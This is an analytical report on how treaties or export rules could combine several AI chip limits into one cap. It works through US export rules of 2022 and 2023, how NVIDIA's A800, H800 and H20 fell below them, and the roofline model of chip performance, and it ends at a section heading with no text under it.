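# Combining several AI hardware limits into one cap: conjunctive thresholds, weighted indexes and minimum-based formulas

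## Hardware limits, substitution and the three ways to combine them

An AI hardware limit is a ceiling on the computing equipment that a country, a company or a single site may own, buy or operate. The largest AI models need thousands of advanced chips, so the United States has restricted exports of these chips since October 2022, and several proposed international agreements would control the chips of their members. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and note that drafters can set the ceiling as a total number of operations, a speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), or a score from US export law called total processing performance, all of which measure only arithmetic.

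A chip's usefulness for AI depends on its arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and power. A party limited on one of these dimensions can often buy more of another to compensate. An agreement that covers several dimensions therefore needs a rule for combining them. Under a conjunctive threshold, each dimension has its own limit, and exceeding any one of them is a violation. A weighted index multiplies each dimension by a chosen weight and adds the results into a single score. A minimum-based formula counts only the scarcest input. No published study seems to compare all three for AI hardware, so much of the comparison has to rest on simple calculations from published chip figures.

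### What the five dimensions do

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, using a very large body of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and arithmetic speed limits how fast most training runs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 200 years to train the model and ten thousand would need a little over a week, though no real cluster sustains full speed.

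Memory capacity determines what fits on a chip. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). An H100 holds 80 GB, so the model needs at least two. The chips must also hold the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text processed so far. By Patel and Singh's figures, a text of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would add about 43 GB.

The rate at which a chip reads its memory matters most when a model generates text, because the chip has to read every parameter again for each token. For example, an H100 reads 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second, so it can read all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter, 16 GB model about 210 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most about 210 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only about 0.02 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all of the time. When the chip reads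 the user's prompt, it processes all the tokens together and uses each parameter many times per read, so arithmetic is the bottleneck, as Patel and Singh explain.

Models too large for one chip need interconnect, because the chips that share the work must exchange partial results. Some ways of dividing a model require very frequent exchanges. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) names two, tensor parallelism (several chips share one multiplication) and expert parallelism (different chips hold different sub-networks), and reports that many operators keep both within a single server because links between servers are too slow. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, cites an NVIDIA result for inference in which the share of arithmetic speed in use fell by a factor of 3.5 as clusters with poor networking grew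 from 8 chips to 64. It adds that many workloads suffer little or no such loss.

Power limits computation indirectly, by capping how many chips a site can run. It interests inspectors because a large electricity supply is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt site with roughly 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. The chip itself is rated at 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment account for the difference.

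### Five reference chips

The table lists two NVIDIA chips from the same generation (H100 and H200), a third that NVIDIA slowed down to meet US export rules (H20), a competitor from AMD (MI325X) and Huawei's Ascend 910C. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth, both directions (GB/s) | Power (W) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
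|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 700 | 15,824 | 1.00 |
| H200 SXM | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 700 | 15,824 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 148 | – | – | – | – | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| MI325X | 1,307 | 256 | 6.0 | 896 | 1,000 | 20,918 | 1.32 |
| Ascend 910C | 758 | 128 | 3.2 | – | – | 12,125 | 0.77 |

A dash means the figure is missing. The H100 and H200 rows come from NVIDIA's specifications and the MI325X row from AMD's data sheet. For the H20, IFP gives 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which implies 148 trillion at 16 bits. The Ascend row doubles the values that Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) list for one die (a piece of silicon) in *Ascend to Science*, because *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes the 910C as two dies in one package. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on software for these chips, gives the same memory figures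 but counts 24 matrix cores per die where Xue and colleagues count 25, so the row's arithmetic speed may be a few percent too high.

Several of these figures would double or halve under another counting convention, and a treaty that didn't specify one would let its members use whichever suited them. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 16 bits, but that number assumes sparsity, a shortcut that works only if at least two of every four values are zero. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, halve it to get the "dense" speed, and warn that mixing sparse and dense figures in one comparison doubles a chip's apparent arithmetic speed. Similarly, AMD's seven links of 128 GB/s add up to 896 GB/s counting traffic in both directions, while SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X* gives 448 GB/s in one direction for the same chip.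 Power ratings are even less fixed, since NVIDIA describes the H100's 700 watts as a configurable maximum.

Total processing performance (TPP) is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length), with the 2 because each step is one multiplication and one addition. TPP uses the chip's speed on dense operations, and if a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest product counts. For the H100 the bit length hardly matters, because its speed doubles when the length halves. This is not true of newer chips. By IFP's figures, NVIDIA's GB300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives products of 40,000 and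 60,000. Its TPP is therefore 60,000, although IFP found in December 2025 that developers were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed for training.

H100-equivalents measure a quantity of hardware by the number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed, which is the hardware's speed in operations per second divided by 989 trillion.

### Why a limit on one dimension invites substitution

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, so a limit on arithmetic speed applies equally to both chips. But the H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth, and NVIDIA projects that it runs Llama 2 70B up to 1.9 times as fast. IFP explains that the model leaves little room on the H100 for the key-value cache, so the chip can serve only a few requests at a time.

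The effect is larger across a whole fleet. Suppose an agreement caps a party's arithmetic throughput at that of 100 H100s but doesn't limit memory. With H100s, the party gets 8,000 GB of memory and 335 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It could instead buy 100 H200s and get 14,100 GB and 480 TB/s. Or it could buy 75 MI325Xs, which stay just under the cap, and get 450 TB/s and 19,200 GB, 2.4 times the memory capacity of the H100s. These figures are calculated from the table and ignore price and supply. Del Sozzo and colleagues similarly criticize the US chip controls because their limits on processors cover neither memory size nor memory bandwidth.

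Per-chip limits also let buyers substitute quantity for speed. Seven H20s have slightly more combined arithmetic speed than one H100, and IFP argues that speed per chip matters little strategically wherever buyers can network chips into clusters. Money, power and interconnect then become the buyer's constraints.

Software improvements can also substitute for hardware. According to IFP, storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory and bandwidth that each parameter needs. Changes in model design save memory too. In Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for a 128,000-token text falls from 69 GB for Llama 2 7B to 17 GB for the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, mainly because groups of the model's attention units share their stored values. Hardware limits don't measure these savings, so a cap on memory becomes less restrictive over time even if everyone complies with it.

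One hardware resource can substitute for another only up to a point. More memory will not speed up a training run that is limited by arithmetic speed. The scarcest input tends to determine a task's performance, which is the argument for the minimum-based formula.

### The three rules

Each dimension comes in its own unit, so the first step is to remove the units. For dimension i, let aᵢ be the measured amount and Lᵢ the limit. The ratio to the limit is

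rᵢ = aᵢ / Lᵢ

and a ratio of 1 means exactly at the limit. The amounts can describe one chip or a whole fleet, so long as the limits do the same.

A weighted index can give odd results if the amounts are not first put on a common scale. Li and colleagues describe a pricing unit from Kohlenberg's *A Compute Commodity Clearinghouse* (2026) that applies weights to the raw numbers: 0.50 for arithmetic, 0.10 for processor (CPU) speed, 0.20 for memory capacity and 0.20 for memory bandwidth. For an H100 the sum is 0.50 × 989 + 0.10 × 120 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.20 × 3,350 = 1,192.5. Memory capacity and memory bandwidth have the same weight, but bandwidth supplies 56% of the total and capacity 1.3%, only because bandwidth in GB/s is a large number. Li and colleagues avoid this by dividing each amount by the H100's value before weighting it.

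The three rules can be illustrated with a fleet at 1.3 times the limit for arithmetic speed, 0.8 times the limit for memory capacity and 0.6 times the limit for interconnect bandwidth.

| Rule | Score | Violation if | Score of the fleet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive threshold | max rᵢ | score exceeds 1 | 1.3 | violation |
| Weighted index, equal weights | Σ wᵢrᵢ | score exceeds 1 | 0.9 | permitted |
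| Minimum-based formula | min rᵢ | score exceeds 1 | 0.6 | permitted |

The weights wᵢ are zero or positive and add up to 1. Under that condition the three scores always fall in the same order:

min rᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢrᵢ ≤ max rᵢ

Replacing every rᵢ in the sum with max rᵢ cannot lower the sum, and the result is max rᵢ × Σ wᵢ = max rᵢ, which proves the upper bound. Replacing every rᵢ with min rᵢ proves the lower bound in the same way. A fleet that violates the cap under the minimum-based formula therefore also violates it under the index, whatever the weights. A fleet that violates it under the index has at least one ratio above 1 and also breaches the conjunctive threshold. So with the same limits, the conjunctive threshold is the strictest of the three and the minimum-based formula is the most lenient. The three give the same value only when all the ratios are equal.

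This ordering of the formulas by strictness assumes that the limits are the same. Negotiators who choose a lenient formula can set lower limits to make up for it. If they halve all three limits in the example, the ratios become 2.6, 1.6 and 1.2, and the fleet is in violation even under the minimum-based formula. The ordering therefore does not by itself show which of two treaties is stricter. It also fails if the weights do not add up to 1. With three weights of 0.5, a party exactly at every limit would score 1.5 and violate the index while meeting the conjunctive threshold.

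### "All limits met" and "all limits crossed"

The word "all" can describe either the strictest rule or the most lenient one. Under a conjunctive threshold, a party complies only when *all limits are met*, so a single ratio above 1 puts it in violation. Under a minimum-based formula, the rule applies only when *all limits are crossed*, so a single ratio at or below 1 exempts the party.

Both texts can join their conditions with "and", which makes them easy to confuse. In the first, "and" joins the conditions for compliance: arithmetic within its limit *and* interconnect within its limit. In the second, it joins the conditions for a violation, so a fleet must exceed both limits to break the rule. The opposite of "A and B" is "not A or not B", so moving the "and" from compliance to violation turns the first rule into the second. The example fleet violates the first text but not the second.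 The US chip rule of October 2022 used the second form, and its controls applied only to chips that met two conditions "simultaneously", as Del Sozzo and colleagues put it.

### Three tests for a combined limit

One way to judge the rules is by how easily a party can game them by adding useful hardware without pushing its score above 1. To satisfy the conjunctive threshold, the example fleet has to shed 23% of its arithmetic speed, even though it is below the memory and interconnect limits. Under the equal-weight index, it can instead raise its arithmetic ratio from 1.3 to 1.6, because its low memory and interconnect ratios offset the increase. Under the minimum-based formula, it can multiply its arithmetic speed by a hundred, as long as its interconnect ratio stays at 0.6. Whether such a lopsided fleet would be worth building depends on the task.

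The three methods also differ in how much their results depend on chosen weights. In the example, let arithmetic have the weight w and let the other two dimensions share the rest equally. The score is then 1.3w + 0.7(1 − w), which exceeds 1 when w exceeds one half. Two delegations that disagree over whether w should be 0.45 or 0.55 are therefore in effect disagreeing over whether this fleet is legal. The conjunctive threshold and the minimum-based formula have no weights, but negotiators still have to choose their limits. In an index, raising a dimension's limit has the same effect as lowering its weight, because only the quotient wᵢ / Lᵢ affects the score. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for their own unit, showing that multiplying a dimension's reference value by some factor divides its effective weight by the same factor. A negotiator who loses the argument over weights can therefore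 seek the same result by arguing over limits.

The remaining test is whether a rule lets inspectors confirm or exclude a violation from the one ratio they can measure with confidence. This matters because inspectors rarely measure all five dimensions equally well. They may have a good estimate of a site's power, for instance, but no access to its memory or cables.

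## The US chip rule of October 2022: controlled only if two limits were both crossed

A US export rule for AI chips is the clearest example of a minimum-based formula in force, although its text contains no formula. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip crossed two limits at once. The bureau reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, so the rule effectively barred most Chinese buyers from getting controlled chips.

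One limit was a transfer rate of 600 GB/s, added up in both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs. Traffic to the chip's working memory did not count, so this was a limit on interconnect bandwidth. The other limit was a processing score of 4,800. The score is nearly the same quantity as TPP, which the bureau defined more fully a year later. A chip could reach 4,800 in any of four ways, written for ordinary digital processors, other digital units such as artificial neurons, analog units, and mixtures of these, so that unusual designs were also covered. The rule joined the score and the transfer rate with "and", so a chip had to reach both limits to be controlled.

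With P for the processing score and C for the transfer rate in GB/s, the rule amounts to

score = min(P / 4,800, C / 600)

and a chip needed a licence if the score was 1 or more. (The text reads "or more", so a chip exactly at both limits was already controlled.)

The same rule also had a lower tier, which covered any chip that reached 8 trillion operations per second *or* 150 GB/s, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*. This tier mattered only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. The bureau chose "and" rather than "or" for the controls on China.

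### The A800 and H800

The A100, NVIDIA's leading data-centre chip before the H100, only just crossed both limits. Its 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits give a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connection to other chips ran at exactly 600 GB/s. By November 2022, NVIDIA was selling the A800 as a replacement for the Chinese market, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*. The H800 followed in 2023, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used it.

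| Chip | Processing score | Ratio to 4,800 | NVLink (GB/s) | Ratio to 600 | Minimum | 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.67 | free |
| H100 SXM | 15,824 | 3.30 | 900 | 1.50 | 1.50 | controlled |
| H800 PCIe | 12,104 | 2.52 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.67 | free |

The ratios are calculated from published specifications. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for buyers of Lenovo servers, lists NVLink speed as the only difference between the A100 and the A800. For the H800, Lenovo Press lists 1,513 trillion operations per second with sparsity, or about 756 without it. The H800 in the table has a lower processing score than the SXM module in the row above because it is an add-in card, a slower form of the chip. The H800 card is slower than the equivalent H100 card only in NVLink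 and in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for physical simulation but hardly at all for AI.

Sources disagree about the H800's interconnect bandwidth. Data Center Dynamics cited a Reuters report of about 300 GB/s, and *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats that number. Lenovo's figure of 400 GB/s is probably better because it comes from the specifications of a product Lenovo sold. At 300 GB/s, the ratio would be 0.5 and the rule would still not control the chip.

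It is also unclear whether a chip's PCIe connection, which links it to the host computer, counts along with NVLink. The phrase "over all inputs and outputs" suggests that it does. PCIe adds 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 GB/s for the H800, which raises their ratios to 0.77 and 0.88. Both chips stay below the limit, but the H800 is much closer to it than its NVLink speed alone suggests. At least one commenter asked the bureau to explain how to calculate the rate.

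CSIS argues that the interconnect limit was easy to evade, because a manufacturer could understate a chip's speed or sell a chip with a "configurable" speed that the buyer raises later. The 2022 text covered configurable chips, since it applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the controlled rate. An NVIDIA spokesperson also said, in HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, that buyers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. Understating the speed was more feasible, because the bureau used the highest rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. But CSIS names no chip sold this way, and NVIDIA did not need to evade the limit because it could openly sell a chip with slower links.

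Between the A800 and the H800, the arithmetic ratio rose from 1.04 to 2.52 while the minimum stayed at 0.67. The rule did not limit arithmetic speed for chips below the interconnect threshold, so NVIDIA could have continued exporting each new generation at full arithmetic speed as long as it kept interconnect bandwidth at 400 GB/s.

### What the reduced chips could still do

For many tasks, an A800 was as useful as an A100. It kept the A100's arithmetic speed, its 80 GB of memory and its memory bandwidth of about 2 TB/s, so a job that fitted on one chip ran just as fast. A minimum-based formula would understate the A800's usefulness for these tasks, rating it at about two thirds of an A100.

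For a job spread over several chips, the cut lengthens only the time spent waiting for NVLink. Suppose that this waiting takes up a share f of the running time on A100s. On A800s the job then takes

1 + f × (600/400 − 1) = 1 + 0.5f

times as long. If f is 10%, the job takes 5% longer, and the buyer can make up most of the loss by adding about 5% more chips. For an H800 module with 400 GB/s in place of an H100 with 900 GB/s, the same share gives 12.5%. The 10% is only an illustration, since the true share varies with the model and with how well the software overlaps communication and arithmetic. NVLink also usually connects chips within one server. Lenovo's A800 board joins four chips, for example, and its bridge for add-in cards joins two. Traffic between servers mostly travels over a separate network, which NVIDIA did not slow down.

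The best-known demonstration came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its technical report of December 2024 describes training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or eight weeks if all the chips ran without a break. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip, about 15%, for handling communication, and arranged the model so that each token needed sub-networks on at most four servers. Reserving the blocks was a form of substitution, because it gave up processing power to make better use of scarce interconnect. The 15% overstates the penalty for using the export version, because those blocks also managed the network between servers, which an H100 cluster would have needed too. DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s for comparison, so the size of the penalty is unknown, but it was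 clearly small enough for DeepSeek to train a leading model.

The US government had reached a similar view a year earlier, when it revised the rule in October 2023. The bureau wrote that it had learned of additional chips that could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. The passage does not name the A800 or H800, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, connects it to the chips that NVIDIA and others had designed to stay below the 2022 limits.

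### The replacement of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced interconnect in the test with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's die area in square millimetres. It also added a lighter tier for chips that exporters could ship to China if they notified the bureau at least 25 days ahead and the government did not object. The tiers for chips designed or marketed for data centres were as follows.

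| Tier | Condition |
|---|---|
| Licence | TPP of 4,800 or more, *or* (TPP of 1,600 or more *and* density of 5.92 or more) |
| Advance notice | (TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 *and* density from 1.6 to below 5.92), *or* (TPP of 1,600 or more *and* density from 3.2 to below 5.92) |
| Free | everything else |

With T for TPP and D for density, the licence tier can be written as

score = max(T / 4,800, min(T / 1,600, D / 5.92))

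and again applies from 1 upwards. The "or" on the outside works like a conjunctive threshold, since a chip has to stay below both branches to escape. The "and" inside the second branch works like the 2022 rule, since a chip escapes that branch by staying below either number. The A800 and the H800 crossed the first branch on arithmetic alone, with ratios of 1.04 and 2.52, and their slow links no longer helped them.

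In the revision, the bureau confusingly tells a commenter that it is retaining the transfer rate in this part of the regulation, but the new legal text has no such condition. The rate remains only in the lower tier for Iran and similar destinations.

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A limit on TPP alone would not prevent this, because dividing a design into smaller chips lowers the TPP of each one. Their density stays the same because arithmetic speed and area fall together. The H100 has a die of 814 mm² and a density of about 19.4. If NVIDIA cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would be 19.4. NVIDIA would have to cut the design into ten to bring each chip's TPP below 1,600. CSET adds that a manufacturer could not then avoid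 the control by putting the pieces back together on one circuit board, because the bureau adds up all the chips on a board.

According to CSET, the bureau did not simply lower the TPP limit to 1,600 for every chip because that would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. Density separates old designs from new ones. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on an 800 mm² die has a density of 2.5 and needs no licence, while a newer chip with the same TPP on a 300 mm² die has a density of 6.7 and does need one. The density limit of 5.92 also seems to follow from the older TPP limit of 4,800, since a chip with exactly that TPP has a density of 5.92 if its die measures 811 mm², about the size of the H100's. If so, the density test extended the old limit to smaller dies made with equally advanced technology, though this is an inference from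 the numbers.

Neither branch counts memory or interconnect. The 2023 rule combined several conditions, all concerning arithmetic speed and the area of silicon that produced it.

### How the H20 fitted beneath the new limits

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the 2023 rule much as it had designed the A800 for the 2022 rule. It used the H100's large die with much of the arithmetic disabled. The H20's TPP is 2,368. Dividing that by the die area of 814 mm² gives a density of about 2.9. The bureau counts the whole area of a logic die, so disabling part of it lowers both TPP and density.

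The H20 was far from needing a licence, as its TPP and density were each 49% of their limits of 4,800 and 5.92. It was much closer to the notice tier, which had two branches. Its TPP was 1.3% below the first branch's threshold of 2,400, and its density was 9% below the second's threshold of 3.2. It had to stay below both thresholds because its density was high enough for the first branch and its TPP was high enough for the second.

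A chip above 2,400 could also have avoided control, but only with a density below 1.6, which would have required more than 1,500 mm² of silicon, almost twice the H100's die. A chip just under 2,400 needed more than 750 mm², about six times the area an H100 uses for the same processing performance. Complying with the density test therefore took much more silicon, whereas NVIDIA could meet the 2022 rule by slowing the link between chips.

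The new rule reduced the arithmetic that buyers could get on one chip, but it did not limit memory bandwidth or interconnect speed. NVIDIA gave the H20 about 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, against 3.35 TB/s for the H100, and the full 900 GB/s of NVLink. Those features suit text generation, and the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 on grounds that included them. The H20 would also have passed the 2022 rule, whatever its interconnect speed, because its arithmetic ratio was only 0.49.

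### The case for requiring both

Kendler (2022), who was in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, explained in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the 2022 controls covered only chips that were both very fast and able to send data to other chips very rapidly. She said the government had kept the measures narrow to minimize their effect on commercial trade. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so a fast chip with poor connections seemed a much smaller concern.

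The rule did not control NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, because it joined its two limits with "and" and the card crossed only one. The card has a TPP above 4,800, but it has no NVLink and connects through PCIe at about 64 GB/s, so its interconnect ratio was 0.11. If the bureau had joined the limits with "or", the rule would have controlled this card. It might also have controlled chips for network switches, which move a lot of data but do little arithmetic. The bureau later stated that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment.

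Once the bureau dropped the interconnect limit, it needed another way to tell gaming cards from data-centre chips. It exempted chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800, and put faster ones, including the RTX 4090, in the notice tier. According to CSET, a high-bandwidth connection socket is one sign that a chip is meant for data centres. Interconnect therefore became evidence of a chip's purpose, with no numerical limit. This test is harder to evade by lowering a specification, but it depends more on the judgement of officials and lawyers.

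The rule failed partly because the bureau set the interconnect limit at exactly the A100's speed, so cutting the links by a third was more than enough to escape it. If the bureau had used 150 GB/s, the number in its own lower tier, the A800's interconnect ratio would have been 2.67 and the chip would have needed a licence. To avoid that, NVIDIA would have had to cut the A100's links by more than three quarters. By the formula above, a job that spent 10% of its time waiting for NVLink would then have taken about 30% longer. The RTX 4090 would still have needed no licence. A minimum-based formula can therefore be much stricter than the 2022 rule while leaving the same gaming cards uncontrolled.

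A lower interconnect limit would still have left arithmetic uncapped for chips below it, which was the rule's other weakness. Buyers could have compensated for slower links with more chips, better software or, as DeepSeek did, by giving up some arithmetic capacity. CSIS treats underestimating large numbers of weaker chips as a separate mistake from the choice of interconnect. The 2022 rule let a Chinese buyer get the A100's full arithmetic speed without a licence. Later rules limited arithmetic directly, and under them Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled NVIDIA chips at 23.6 times, before policy changes that would narrow it.

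The United States could correct its rule alone. According to CSIS, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if NVIDIA redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" to enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day". In practice, NVIDIA took about a month to put the A800 on sale, and the bureau took a year to close the gap. Under a treaty, the other parties would also have to agree to the correction, including any that had already bought the chips.

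## Effective compute as a minimum: the roofline model and a study of chip designs

The 2022 chip rule scored a chip by the lower of two ratios, regardless of what the buyer planned to run on it. Computer engineers also estimate speed by taking a minimum, but their formula accounts for the task. Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced the standard version in *Roofline* (2008) to help programmers judge how fast their code could run on the varied processors of the time.

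### Deriving the roofline

Suppose a task needs W arithmetic operations and has to move Q bytes between the chip and its memory. The chip can perform P operations per second and move B bytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least W / P seconds and the memory traffic at least Q / B seconds. If the chip does both at once, the task takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

time ≥ max(W / P, Q / B)

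Speed is W divided by time. With I for the arithmetic intensity W / Q, this gives

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

On a graph with I along the bottom, the attainable speed rises in a slope and then runs flat at P, hence the name. The slope meets the flat part at I = P / B, which engineers call the ridge point. Memory bandwidth is the binding input for tasks to the left of the ridge point, and arithmetic speed for tasks to the right. (Williams and colleagues call I "operational intensity", because arithmetic intensity then referred to traffic between the processor and its cache, a small store on the chip. They count only the traffic that goes on to main memory.)

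The intensity I of a language model is easy to estimate. For each token, the chip uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition, and at 16 bits the parameter takes up 2 bytes. Generating text for a single user therefore involves about 1 operation per byte. If the chip serves 20 users together, it uses each parameter 20 times per read, and the intensity is about 20. For processing a prompt of 300 tokens, it is about 300. These estimates ignore the key-value cache, which the chip must read separately for each user.

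Williams and colleagues tested the model on four computers and four common tasks from scientific computing, and the measured speeds fell within the predicted bounds in all 16 cases. A limit on peak arithmetic speed would have ranked two of the machines in the wrong order. The Intel Xeon had a peak of 75 billion FLOP/s and the IBM Cell 29 billion, yet the Cell was faster on all four tasks. On one of them, a heat-flow calculation, the Cell reached 14.2 billion FLOP/s and the Xeon 2.5 billion. The Xeon needed at least 6.7 operations per byte to reach its peak, and none of the tasks had more than 1.64.

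The roofline is an upper bound, and poorly written software can fall far below it. On an AMD processor with a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s, code that lacked two standard optimizations could not exceed 2.2 billion. The gap is smaller for AI but still large. *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimates that well-optimized work typically uses 35–50% of peak arithmetic speed, and other work as little as 10–20%. For a treaty, the upper bound is probably the better quantity to cap, since a party can improve its software later without buying anything an inspector could count.

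### Interconnect and memory capacity

When many chips share a task, they also have to exchange data. Let C be the rate at which a chip can exchange bytes with the others, and J the number of operations it performs per byte exchanged. If the exchange overlaps fully with the other work, the formula gains a third term:

attainable speed per chip = min(P, B × I, C × J)

Williams and colleagues expected the model to work for other kinds of traffic, and later slides from Berkeley Lab list network bandwidth among the possible bounds. An H100 with 900 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth needs about 1,100 operations per byte exchanged to keep its arithmetic units busy. The export version, with 400 GB/s, needs about 2,470.

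In practice, chips often have to stop and wait for one another. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from NVIDIA's research division, model text generation as

time = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + exposed delay

where the exposed delay is the waiting that the chips cannot hide behind other work. Because the delay is added to the rest, a party can partly make up for slow links with faster memory, which a pure minimum rules out. If a step takes 8 milliseconds of memory reading and 2 of waiting, doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the total from 10 to 6 milliseconds. The minimum is therefore a good description of arithmetic and memory, and a rougher one of interconnect.

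The delay in this model also depends on how long a message takes to arrive. An interconnect limit in GB/s would not measure this, because it covers only bandwidth. Davies and colleagues assume that each synchronization takes 0.2 microseconds in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in larger groups. They predict that a single user of Llama 3 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, would get 86 tokens per second from 8 chips and 776 from 128, or about nine times the speed from 16 times as many chips.

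Memory capacity fits the formula even less well, because it mainly determines whether a job can run at all. By Davies and colleagues' figures, serving Llama 3 405B to 32 users, each with 64,000 tokens of text, takes at least 881 GB, or twelve H100s or seven H200s. Spare capacity still has some value, because it lets a chip serve more users together, which raises the arithmetic intensity. A formula that holds the intensity fixed leaves out this effect, which probably helps explain why the H200's projected speed-up on Llama 2 70B is larger than its gain in memory bandwidth.

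### The H100, the H20 and the choice of reference task

The following table applies the two-term roofline to the five reference chips at 16-bit precision. All results are calculations from published specifications, assuming 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the H20.

| Chip | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Attainable speed at 20 operations per byte (trillion FLOP/s) | At 100 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
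| H100 | 295 | 67 | 335 | 989 |
| H200 | 206 | 96 | 480 | 989 |
| H20 | 37 | 80 | 148 | 148 |
| MI325X | 218 | 120 | 600 | 1,307 |
| Ascend 910C | 237 | 64 | 320 | 758 |

The H20 is 19% faster than the H100 at 20 operations per byte, but the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at 300. The two chips are equally fast at about 44 operations per byte, where the H100's memory delivers just enough data for 148 trillion FLOP/s, the H20's peak.

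A treaty that capped attainable speed would therefore have to say at which intensity. Suppose the cap is E. A chip or fleet complies if min(P, B × I) is at most E, which is the same as

min(P / E, B / (E / I)) ≤ 1

This is a minimum-based formula with a limit of E on arithmetic speed and E / I on memory bandwidth. Negotiators fix the ratio between the two limits when they choose the reference task. Conversely, any minimum-based formula with limits on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth implies a reference task, even if nobody chose one. Its intensity is the arithmetic limit divided by the bandwidth limit. If drafters use the H100's specifications as the limits, the implied task has 295 operations per byte, which is much closer to training or reading a prompt than to generating text. The 2022 US rule in effect assumed a task with 500 16-bit operations per byte exchanged between chips.

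Under a cap equal to 100,000 H100s, a party could own about 84,000 H20s if the reference task had 20 operations per byte, and about 668,000 if it had 300. A party that already owned many H20s would therefore have a strong incentive to argue for 300.

Even with text generation as the reference task, the H20's rating relative to the H100 depends on the model being run. For 32 users served together, Davies and colleagues calculate an arithmetic intensity of about 42 for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. Their analysis assumes 8-bit arithmetic, at which the H20 reaches 296 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 1,979 trillion. On Llama, the roofline gives the H20 166 trillion operations per second and the H100 139 trillion, a ratio of 1.19. On DeepSeek-V3, it gives them 296 trillion and 301 trillion, a ratio of 0.98.

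Software also changes the intensity of a given task. In Williams and colleagues' tests, a different way of writing results to memory raised the intensity of a fluid simulation from 0.70 to 1.07. A treaty would have to specify the model, the number format, the number of users, the length of their texts and perhaps the code.

A minimum thus avoids explicit weights, but the choice of reference task also determines how much each hardware limit counts. Engineers can at least measure a task's intensity, so two delegations that disagree about the intensity of text generation can settle the question by running a model, whereas no experiment shows that memory should count for 20% of a score. The delegations would still have to agree on which task matters, which they can't decide by measurement.

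### A search for designs that comply

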